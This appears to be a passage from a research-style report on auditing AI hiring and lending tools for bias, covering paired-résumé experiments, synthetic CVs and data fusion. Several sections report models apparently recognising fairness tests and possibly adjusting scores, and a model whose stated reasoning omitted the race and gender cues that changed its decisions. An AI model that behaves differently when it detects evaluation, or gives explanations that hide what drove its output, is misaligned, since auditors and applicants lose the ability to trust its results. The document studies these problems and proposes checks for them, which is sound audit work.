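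The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, generally with four résumés each, and randomly assigned each résumé a name common among white or Black Americans. The NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* reports that applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black names about 15. That is an impact ratio of about 0.67. The version published in the *American Economic Review* also reports that a better résumé helped applicants with white names more than it helped those with Black names.

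In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation above the average had a gap of 4.0 points and one the same distance below had a gap of 0.2. The gap between men and women was not statistically significant on average, but it varied more between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favoured men and others favoured women.

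These experiments measured how real employers responded to applications for real vacancies. The outcome, a phone call or message that a real applicant would have wanted, reflected everything the employer did with the application, including any use of software and any recruiter's decision to overrule it. A template audit involves no employer, so the auditor sees only the tool's scores and must assume that customers configure the tool and act on its scores in similar ways. Kline and colleagues' findings make that assumption look risky, because equal treatment of men and women on average across companies can hide individual companies that discriminate in opposite directions. Newer tests of language models also lack real employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, copies the design of Kline and colleagues but has models evaluate the candidates.

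Field experiments also capture only part of the hiring process, a "thin slice" in the words of Vecchione and colleagues. They cite a review of more than 100 such studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Researchers can't use résumés to test jobs that are filled through friends.

A gap in callbacks also doesn't reveal the employer's motive. The employer might dislike Black applicants or might use race to guess at productivity. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which sets out a formal definition of discrimination for these experiments, notes that US law treats both as disparate treatment. A paired test therefore comes close to testing for disparate treatment, because it checks whether an application would have received a different answer if the applicant had appeared to belong to another group.

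### A tool that passes the test and still produces a disparity

A hiring tool can have a disparate impact if it advances only applicants without a gap in employment. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A have no gap, compared with 420 of 1,000 in group B, perhaps because more people in group B took time out to look after children. The tool would then advance 60% of group A and 42% of group B.

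An auditor who cannot see these applicants writes 500 templates, 300 of them without a gap, and sends each one twice, with a group A name and a group B name. The tool never looks at names, so it advances 300 of the 500 in both sets:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented applicants advanced | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Real applicants advanced | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.70 |

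The paired test correctly finds that no applicant would have done better under another name. But group B's real impact ratio is 0.70, well below the four-fifths threshold. This disparity comes from differences between the real applicant pools, which the test deliberately removes by giving both groups the same employment histories, so more templates or more realistic ones would not reveal it.

The two effects can be separated. Let R(B, b) be the share of group B's real applicants whom the tool advances when they carry their own group's signals, and R(B, a) the share it would advance if the same people carried group A's signals. Then:

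R(A, a) − R(B, b) = [ R(B, a) − R(B, b) ] + [ R(A, a) − R(B, a) ]

The first bracket is the tool's response to the signal, and the second is the effect of differences between the applicants. In the example, the first is 0 and the second accounts for the whole gap of 0.18. A paired test estimates the first bracket, using the auditor's templates in place of group B's applicants, and gives no information about the second. The economists Bohren, Hull and Imas draw a related distinction, according to the survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022). They separate direct discrimination at one decision from systemic discrimination, which they define as total discrimination minus direct discrimination. Not every difference in the second bracket is discrimination, since the rule behind it might measure something the job requires, but an auditor has to find the disparity before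 anyone can check whether it does.

Chapman, who was evaluating the recruiting tool Alex AI for an employer, made the same objection in a blog post after reading audits by two companies. Chapman recalls an early screening system that favoured lacrosse players because the successful candidates in its training data included many white men from schools with lacrosse teams. If an auditor makes both versions of a résumé from one template, either both candidates play lacrosse or neither does, so the test can't detect the preference. For a similar reason, a tool that deletes names before scoring will pass every name-swapping test, however it scores schools, postcodes and hobbies.

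An auditor who suspects a particular rule can test for it. In the example, sending pairs of résumés that differ only in an employment gap would quickly expose the rule. To calculate the impact ratio of 0.70, the auditor would also need to know how common such gaps are among each group's applicants. Labour statistics might provide an estimate for the workforce, but applicants for a given job may differ from the workforce as a whole. The auditor must also think to test for employment gaps, whereas comparing real selection rates would reveal the disparity without any theory about its cause.

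### What production data alone would miss

Real selection rates can also hide bias. Suppose the tool is changed to advance every gap-free applicant in group A but reject one in six of those in group B because of their names, and that 50% of group A and 60% of group B have no gap. The tool then advances 50% of group A and five-sixths of 60%, which is also 50%, of group B. The impact ratio is 1.00, so an audit under New York's rules would find no disparity. In the formula, the two brackets are 0.10 and −0.10. A paired test would detect the bias, because the tool would accept every gap-free résumé with a group A name and reject one in six with a group B name.

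When production data shows a gap between groups, the cause is often unclear. In FairNow's audit of Ashby, the model judged that men met 69.8% of the job criteria it checked and women 65.7%, and the impact ratios for the lower-scoring groups ran from 0.86 to 0.94. The model might have underrated the women, or the men who applied might have met more of the criteria. FairNow explains in *AI Bias Assessments* that a large difference between groups is not always a sign of bias, because one group's candidates may meet a job's requirements more often. Rescoring the same applications with the names swapped would show whether the names affected the scores.

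This is the best argument for synthetic audits, but it justifies them only as an addition to production data. New York lets employers replace real applicants with invented ones and publish the result as an impact ratio. Readers could easily mistake it for a ratio based on real applicants, because the name and format are the same.

### Keeping the signal clean

Even the narrower question of whether a tool responds to group membership requires a signal that conveys only the group. Auditors usually use names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that a test based on names is valid only if people agree on the race each name suggests, and that names also carry associations with class and region. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their study, but that finding may not apply to other names or to software. Some auditors add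 stronger signals, such as a women's college or membership of an ethnic association. These are more like what appears on real résumés, but a tool may rate one college above another for reasons unrelated to group membership, in which case the paired applicants differ in more than their group.

The problem gets worse when a language model writes the applicants' profiles. In *Bias audits for AI in employment*, Upwage describes asking a model for personas of different races and genders who were equally suited to a job. The model gave a Hispanic man a high-school equivalency certificate and a job in fast food, and a white woman a bachelor's degree and a job as a research assistant. A tool that preferred the woman might have been responding only to her degree. To avoid this, Upwage generated education and work histories separately, at five levels of fit for the job, and attached each history to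 one of 16 combinations of race and gender. It reports that the impact ratios then far exceeded the usual thresholds, although some differences between groups remained.

Upwage was right to remove the stereotypes, because a language model's idea of a typical Hispanic man is not data about the Hispanic men who apply for jobs. But real applicants from different groups may well differ in education, and a tool that weights degrees heavily would then affect the groups differently. Because the audit gives every group the same histories, it cannot detect this effect.

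In the two audits that Chapman read, members of protected groups scored higher than everyone else in all 15 categories, which counted as a pass in both. Chapman suspects that the tool detected the test and adjusted its scores to compensate. Another possibility is that the model that wrote the interviews gave minority candidates slightly better answers. Chapman's post includes a check, suggested by an AI system, that could distinguish these explanations. The auditor removes the demographic markers from a high-scoring candidate's interview, leaves the other words unchanged and scores it again. If the score stays high, the answers were better, and if it drops, the tool was responding to the markers. Two audits are limited evidence, but the check takes little work and any synthetic audit could include it.

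In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) try to separate identity from qualifications as they generate the résumés. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, and they designed the test so that a company can repeat it each time it retrains a model. A language model first writes résumés with no name, age or other identity details. Some deliberately don't match the job, so that the test can also catch a tool that raises the scores of unqualified people whose résumés signal a particular identity. The language model then writes several versions of each résumé with different identity details, and is told to leave the skills and experience unchanged.

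In a demonstration with five jobs, 100 base candidates and nine identity variants, the process produced 90 results, of which 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. Three features of the design make this less reassuring:

- The system ranks the candidates in each variant only against each other. If a tool took 0.10 off every woman's score, the women would keep the same order among themselves, the same people would make the shortlist, and the paper's version of the impact ratio would be 1.00. Only a direct comparison of scores would catch the penalty.
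- To check that a rewrite has not altered a candidate's qualifications, the researchers measure how far the score moves between the base résumé and the variant. That is also their measure of bias, so a large movement could mean either thing.
- The variants change several traits at once. The one with the largest score change combined being a woman, being older and having a disability, so the result cannot be traced to any of the three.

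The direct comparison of scores found only small average shifts, between 0.001 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, all in favour of the variants. The researchers call the exercise a worked example and make no claim about any deployed system.

### CVs modelled on donated ones

*Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of how names affect automated résumé summaries, suggests that synthetic résumés probably give a lower bound on real-world bias, because real résumés also differ in language and style in ways that correlate with group membership. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since differences between applicant pools can also offset a tool's bias, as in the example with an impact ratio of 1.00. An auditor who wants to capture those differences has to start from real people's documents.

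For *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) collected 1,211 CVs donated by 1,139 people in Europe between June 2023 and May 2024. The donors also answered questions about their age, gender, religion, origin and any disability. Half of them were women, about a fifth described themselves as part of a minority group, and 84 reported a disability. Most of the CVs were in Spanish, and office and technical jobs were overrepresented, probably because the researchers recruited online.

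The researchers removed names, addresses and photographs by hand, translated the CVs into English and split their contents into three unlinked tables, so that nobody could easily reconstruct a donor's career. To create a CV, their program takes a job sector, a level of experience and at least one personal trait, and collects the donated CVs that match. It works out how many jobs, qualifications and skills such a person typically lists, and fills the sections with entries from the matching CVs, swapping in universities and employers from donors with similar traits. An automatic check rejects anything too close to a real donor. A research assistant rated the remaining CVs for coherence and kept the 1,730 that scored at least four out of five.

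These CVs contain no names, and the demographic labels are kept separately. Members of a group differ from everyone else in their education, jobs and skills, as the donors did. An auditor can therefore run the CVs through a tool and look for disparate impact, which a name-swapping test cannot detect. The EU lets a company use real ethnicity data only if synthetic data would not be adequate. A dataset like this one is more likely to be adequate for measuring disparate impact than templates with swapped names, but only for the group differences that were preserved when it was made.

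The simulated CVs probably do not preserve real employment gaps. The program assembles each career from entries in different people's CVs, so the time between two jobs depends on which entries it picks. The coherence check also excludes highly divergent careers, such as that of a chief executive who later works as an accounting assistant. People who have emigrated or returned to work after a long absence may be more likely to have such careers, and a screening tool may be more likely to reject them.

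The safeguard for donors also makes small groups harder to simulate, because the program stops unless more than 20 donated CVs match the request. With 84 disabled donors spread over 21 sectors and four levels of experience, few combinations of sector and experience can have enough matches. The donors were also volunteers who had not applied for any particular job, so even a perfect copy of their CVs would not reproduce the selection rates of an actual employer's applicants.

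An auditor who can obtain real applications and query the tool can run both kinds of test. Scoring the applications as they arrived gives R(A, a) and R(B, b). Changing the names and other signals on group B's applications and scoring them again gives R(B, a), so the auditor can calculate both brackets of the formula. The changes need care because a club, a pronoun or a mention of a spouse can contradict the new name. A larger obstacle is that the auditor needs real hiring records, which simulated applicants were meant to replace.

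## Paired résumé tests of language models

An auditor without hiring records can still test the language models behind many screening tools, because anyone can query them for a fee or, in some cases, download them. Researchers have therefore run experiments far larger than the vendors' own audits. The results depend heavily on what the researchers ask the model to do.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

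For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone screen. Each prompt described one candidate, using structured data instead of a full résumé, and gave the employer, job title, location and date, but no job description.

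OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs, which leaves 1,396 pairs for McNemar's test. In 953 of them the model advanced only the white-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. If names had no systematic effect, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, so about 698 would go each way, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or 18.7. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above 698. The researchers used a version of the test that squares the difference, after a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

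χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly what Kline and colleagues found among real employers. McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, but here four pairs share each advertisement. The researchers therefore resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times, which gave a 95% interval for the gap of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

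Seven of the 14 models show the range of results. Positive gaps favour white-coded or male-coded names, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain.

| Model | Candidates advanced | Only white-named advanced | Only Black-named advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
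| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap. The researchers also tested 13 models for gender bias, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and the other two showed no clear gap.

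Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then settled closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they included only one model from 2023. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) summarises some older evidence of bias in favour of white-associated names, from an experiment the pair published in 2024. According to the University of Washington, the three models they tested favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. Those were embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description, so the two experiments are not a clean before-and-after comparison.

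Most of the gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B's race gap, for example, gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is the only one in the audit that would fail the rule, with an impact ratio of about 0.79 for men.

The average gap can be small even when many pairs get different decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but the differences nearly cancelled out. Some names may have helped and others hurt regardless of race, or the model may have answered inconsistently. Submitting each résumé twice under the same name would show how much of the difference comes from inconsistency.

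### Forced choices, ties and list order

The models in that audit judged candidates one at a time. Many other experiments ask a model to choose between two résumés, which can create a disparity that does not appear when the model scores each one separately.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added a section on community work, activities and interests. They varied this section to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background and kept everything above it identical. Each résumé had 30 such versions and one control with no sign of background, for a total of 620. Nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, compared résumés that had the section with résumés that did not. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and varied whether the instructions forbade, allowed or encouraged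 ties.

When the researchers forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio against Anglo candidates was 0.39, which looks like severe adverse impact. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. The forced choices had mostly reflected other preferences, overwhelmingly for whichever résumé came first and also for résumés that included the extra section. A neutral version of the section won 64.8% of its comparisons, and versions that suggested a background won between 58.8% and 63.4%.

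The models also scored each résumé on its own, from 0 to 100. Any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points. Most models recommended every candidate for the shortlist, so the shortlisting test could not have found a disparity.

A forced choice can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in selection rates. If a model consistently rates one candidate at 80.1 and another at 80.0, it will choose the first every time, and the selection rates will be 100% and 0%. The impact ratio exaggerates the gap further, because in a two-way contest every win for one group is a loss for the other. A group that wins 44% of its contests has an impact ratio of 44/56, or 0.79, and fails the four-fifths rule.

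Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it is spurious as a measure of how the models value candidates. But an employer with ten interview slots cannot interview 200 tied candidates, and if its software has to rank them, small preferences and list order will decide who gets an interview. An auditor should therefore test the format the employer uses. Running each comparison in both orders stops list order from favouring a group on average, but candidates in a real list appear in only one order.

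Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared three response formats by sending 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates with ties allowed. The applications covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest racial effect in the rankings, although the two effects could be equal in size given the statistical uncertainty.

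The models also appeared to detect obvious tests. When four applications differed only in the names, every model ranked them as tied. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties on names do not show that they were suppressing a preference. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that suppresses a preference when tested from one that has no preference.

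To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and balanced them so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level. The models then never ranked applications as tied, and described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a hiring penalty larger than about 0.05 places in these rankings. Their results for lending and triage were less precise, and they used only 12 base applications in each field.

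Two reworded prompts at first seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named candidates by 0.32 points, but the researchers then noticed that they had compared the two groups on different applications. When they matched the applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points. An auditor who tests only a subset of the pairs could easily make the same mistake.

The direction of a gap can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more on average for the male versions, but it had advanced women more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

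But the male and female résumés also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a test with 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

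### What realistic context changes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. When the added details were about Meta, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men.

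The researchers suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but removing it made little difference. Asking these three models to reason before answering made the gap disappear. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

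The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning. An auditor who reads a tool's explanations could therefore miss a bias that a paired test would find.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the models' internal activity. They found the direction in which this activity differed between, for example, texts about Black and white candidates. They then moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint along that direction to remove this signal. The gaps generally fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, with little loss of general ability in most of the models. The method requires access to a model's internals, so a vendor that rents a closed model could not use it without the provider's help.

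These tests used a narrow set of résumés, all for information technology jobs, and typically included no detailed job description. The prompts were more realistic than earlier ones but still far from a full hiring process.

The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work for the Japanese company Recruit, asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. The researchers stated each candidate's race or gender outright instead of using names, and found that this label was the main cause of the differences. A tool that sees only names might react less. The advertisements in the gender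 test also had different job titles, so that test did not isolate the effect of wording.

An auditor who tests one generic prompt cannot assume that the result holds for every customer. The auditor could at least repeat the test with several employers' real prompts and job advertisements, including the most selective ones.

### Clues that survive anonymisation

A model may be able to infer an applicant's background from a résumé even when the employer has removed the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for real jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. With the originals, that made 4,100 résumés, none with a name. The models they tested scored above 0.9 at identifying ethnicity and gender, on a scale where 1 is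 perfect.

The languages listed on a résumé seemed to reveal most about ethnicity. One model's score stayed near 0.97 as the researchers removed the other clues, then fell to 0.13 when they removed languages too. But no clues were left by then, so the experiment does not show what the others would have revealed on their own. Chen and Xiao tested this by listing only English on every résumé. Their models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. All of them succeeded when the clues were explicit, and success ranged from 9% to 69% across models when the clues were faintest. An employer can delete a languages field automatically, but it's harder to remove clues from a paragraph about community work without losing useful information.

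The 18 models that Tan and colleagues tested generally ranked Chinese and Caucasian candidates above Malay and Indian ones, with Chinese men most often at the top. When the models scored résumés individually, the researchers counted how often each group had at least one résumé tied for the top score for a job. The highest and lowest groups differed by about 6 percentage points on average. This measure is sensitive because a résumé can lose its place at the top by dropping a single point out of 100. Asking the models for a short explanation before the score did not reliably narrow the gaps, which grew slightly on average.

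Some of the clues may be relevant to the job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin can be useful in Singapore even if an advertisement does not ask for it. The researchers argue that job relevance cannot explain the whole pattern, since the ranking of groups was similar across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also warn that their deliberately stereotyped clues measure how vulnerable a model is, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

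Karvonen and Marks found a similar effect in the United States, but in the opposite direction. They added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Several models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. These universities also differ in other ways, but the edit that removed race from the models' internal activity also shrank this gap, which suggests the models were responding to race.

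### Whether the model picks the better candidate

A model that chose at random would pass all of these tests, given enough candidates, so an auditor also needs to know whether the model being audited can recognise a better applicant.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues created pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better. They wrote a résumé that met exactly the requirements in a real job advertisement. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added the same number of preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. Nine models compared the résumés in each pair and could decline to choose.

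When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one about 90% of the time, GPT-5 about 87% and Llama 3.3 70B only 47%. When they differed by three, the best models were right 98% or 99% of the time. Most errors were refusals to choose. GPT-5 chose the worse candidate in only about 1% of pairs, but most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were of this kind. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models generally did better in the experiment, so current ones may well do better still.

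The researchers also asked models to choose between equally qualified candidates of different races and genders, where the right answer was to decline to choose. Most models chose someone in more than 10% of cases. When forced to choose, several picked white men least often, while GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally.

The models' accuracy was on average 9 points lower on real, anonymised résumés from an online forum than on tidy synthetic ones, so results from synthetic résumés are probably optimistic.

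*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models favor résumés they generated. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. This bias should cancel out in a paired test that changes only the name, because both versions have the same author, but it could distort a test that compares a machine-written résumé with a human-written one. It could also produce a real disparity if one group of applicants uses the employer's model more often, which a paired test would not detect.

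### From a model to a hiring product

A hiring product adds steps around the model. The vendor or employer writes the prompt and may filter out applicants who lack a licence or live too far away before any résumés reach the model. In matching systems like the one Yashwant and colleagues describe, a language model only sorts résumés and job descriptions into structured fields. An embedding model then ranks candidates by similarity, and the system cuts the list at a fixed length. Asking a chatbot for a yes or no on a résumé reveals little about such a system, even if the system includes that chatbot.

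The cut-off alone can change the result of an audit. Suppose a model scores two equally qualified groups on a bell-shaped curve and adds a tenth of a standard deviation to every score in the favoured group:

| Share of other group advanced | Share of favoured group advanced | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.6% | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 | 0.84 |
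| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 | 0.77 |

The bias in the scores is the same in every row, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule only if the employer is very selective. Selectivity also affects comparisons between models. GPT-3.5-turbo had a smaller race gap than Llama-3.1-8B (2.12 points against 3.01), but it advanced 91% of candidates. If both models' underlying scores followed a bell curve, GPT-3.5-turbo would have the stronger bias, because names would have shifted its scores by about 0.13 standard deviations and Llama's by about 0.08.

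Finally, a recruiter may overrule the tool. Employers and regulators often treat this as a safeguard, but it works only if recruiters notice biased advice and resist it.

### How people respond to biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied hiring choices by 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates for a job. Four were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers discarded rounds in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice included both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants saw no advice, balanced advice or simulated AI recommendations that favoured one group.

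Without advice, participants chose both white candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. They did so about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the white candidates, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. The 90% figure corresponds to a selection rate of about 95% for white candidates and about 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. When the AI favoured white candidates less consistently, in about 74% of cases, participants favoured them in 75%. The recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor.

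These participants were not professional recruiters, had little time and faced no consequences for a bad choice. The most extreme recommendations were deliberately unrealistic. The experiment shows that people reviewing a tool's recommendations can reproduce its bias almost unchanged, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real workplaces.

Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a CV database. Recruiters could look at the list or ignore it and search for themselves. They could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender. The researchers took gender from the candidates' own records or inferred it from first names, and divided the selection rate for women by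 the rate for men.

If recruiters had simply contacted the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they ignored the list and 0.85 when they looked at it and then searched for more people. Recruiters who used the list also partly corrected it. The ratio was 0.79 among people they contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards.

This doesn't prove that combining people and AI makes hiring fairer, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. Differences between the vacancies may therefore explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratios also compare contacted candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a month with many vacancies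 in male-dominated fields would lower them. Jobindex also doesn't know which of the people its recruiters contacted were hired.

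## A synthetic population for testing a lender's model

A lender's model usually takes neither a name nor a race as input, so it would pass a name-swapping test even if it approved one racial group far more often than another. To measure that disparity, an auditor needs applicants whose race and finances are related as they are in reality, and can try to create them as a synthetic population. The auditor uses this population to estimate the gap between real groups, whereas a template audit estimates how a model's output changes when a signal such as a name is changed.

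*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that wants to test its loan model for racial bias but has no record of its applicants' race. It proposes combining the bank's data with public statistics that include race.

### Joining two datasets through occupation

Suppose the bank's data contains each applicant's savings, occupation and loan outcome, and census tables give the racial make-up of each occupation. To create a synthetic applicant, a program draws a record from the bank's data, perhaps an office worker with modest savings who repaid a loan. It then looks up the racial mix of office workers in the census and assigns the applicant a race at random in those proportions. In symbols:

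p(outcome, savings, occupation, race) = p(outcome, savings, occupation) × p(race | occupation)

The auditor creates thousands of synthetic applicants, gives their savings and occupations to the bank's model, and compares its approval rates by race. The auditor can also use the applicants' loan outcomes to compare the model's error rates by race.

The researchers also suggest the method for outside auditors, who may see only the model's answers. But these auditors still need data that links savings to occupation. If the bank won't release any, they have to find it elsewhere, for example in a household survey.

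The method works only if race is unrelated to savings and loan outcomes among people in the same occupation. Black and white office workers, for example, must have the same distribution of savings. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) traces the first warning about it to a comment by Sims in 1972. Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026) point out in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence* that, under this assumption, the imported variable adds no predictive power once the shared variables are known. For the bank, each group's approval rate reduces to:

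P(approved | race) = Σ P(approved | occupation) × P(occupation | race)

Because the sum runs over occupations, any gap the auditor finds comes entirely from the groups' different occupations. The method resembles inferring race from names and addresses, but it uses occupation instead.

Ramineni and colleagues also tried a version that sorts people into hidden types and assumes that race, savings and occupation are unrelated within each type. Race and savings can then be related within an occupation, but the auditor has no data to check whether that relationship is correct. *Bayesian mixture modeling for multivariate conditional distributions* (2016) cites simulations in which a model of this kind produced stronger associations than conditional independence implies.

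### How close the results came

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets in which the protected traits are known. Adult has 45,222 people from a US census and records whether each earned more than $50,000. COMPAS has 5,278 criminal defendants and records whether they reoffended, and German Credit has 1,000 borrowers. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset as the real test data. They split the rest by column into an "internal" part without protected traits and an "external" part with them. The two parts shared one variable, such as marital status or housing. The researchers trained a decision tree on the internal part and tested it on real and synthetic people.

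They built six synthetic populations for each dataset, one for each combination of three joining methods and two choices of shared variable. The table shows how far results on these populations were from results on the real data. In the baseline population, the features are all unrelated to each other.

| Dataset and trait | Error in impact ratio | Baseline's error in impact ratio | Error in true positive rate gap |
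|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.063–0.144 | 0.390 | 0.005–0.022 |
| Adult, sex | 0.002–0.162 | 0.669 | 0.030–0.148 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.057 | 0.211 | 0.016–0.063 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016–0.079 | 0.138 | 0.010–0.054 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170–0.218 | 0.195 | 0.048–0.085 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015–0.068 | 0.024 | 0.045–0.071 |

A third measure, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, had errors between 0.000 and 0.069, except for age in German Credit, where they reached 0.150.

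Ramineni and colleagues conclude that the synthetic results closely match the real ones. This is fair for COMPAS, but an error of 0.14, as for race in Adult, could make an impact ratio of 0.70 appear as 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. The best method also varied. In Adult, the hidden-type version had the smallest errors in the impact ratio for race and the largest for sex. An auditor without the real results would not know which version to trust.

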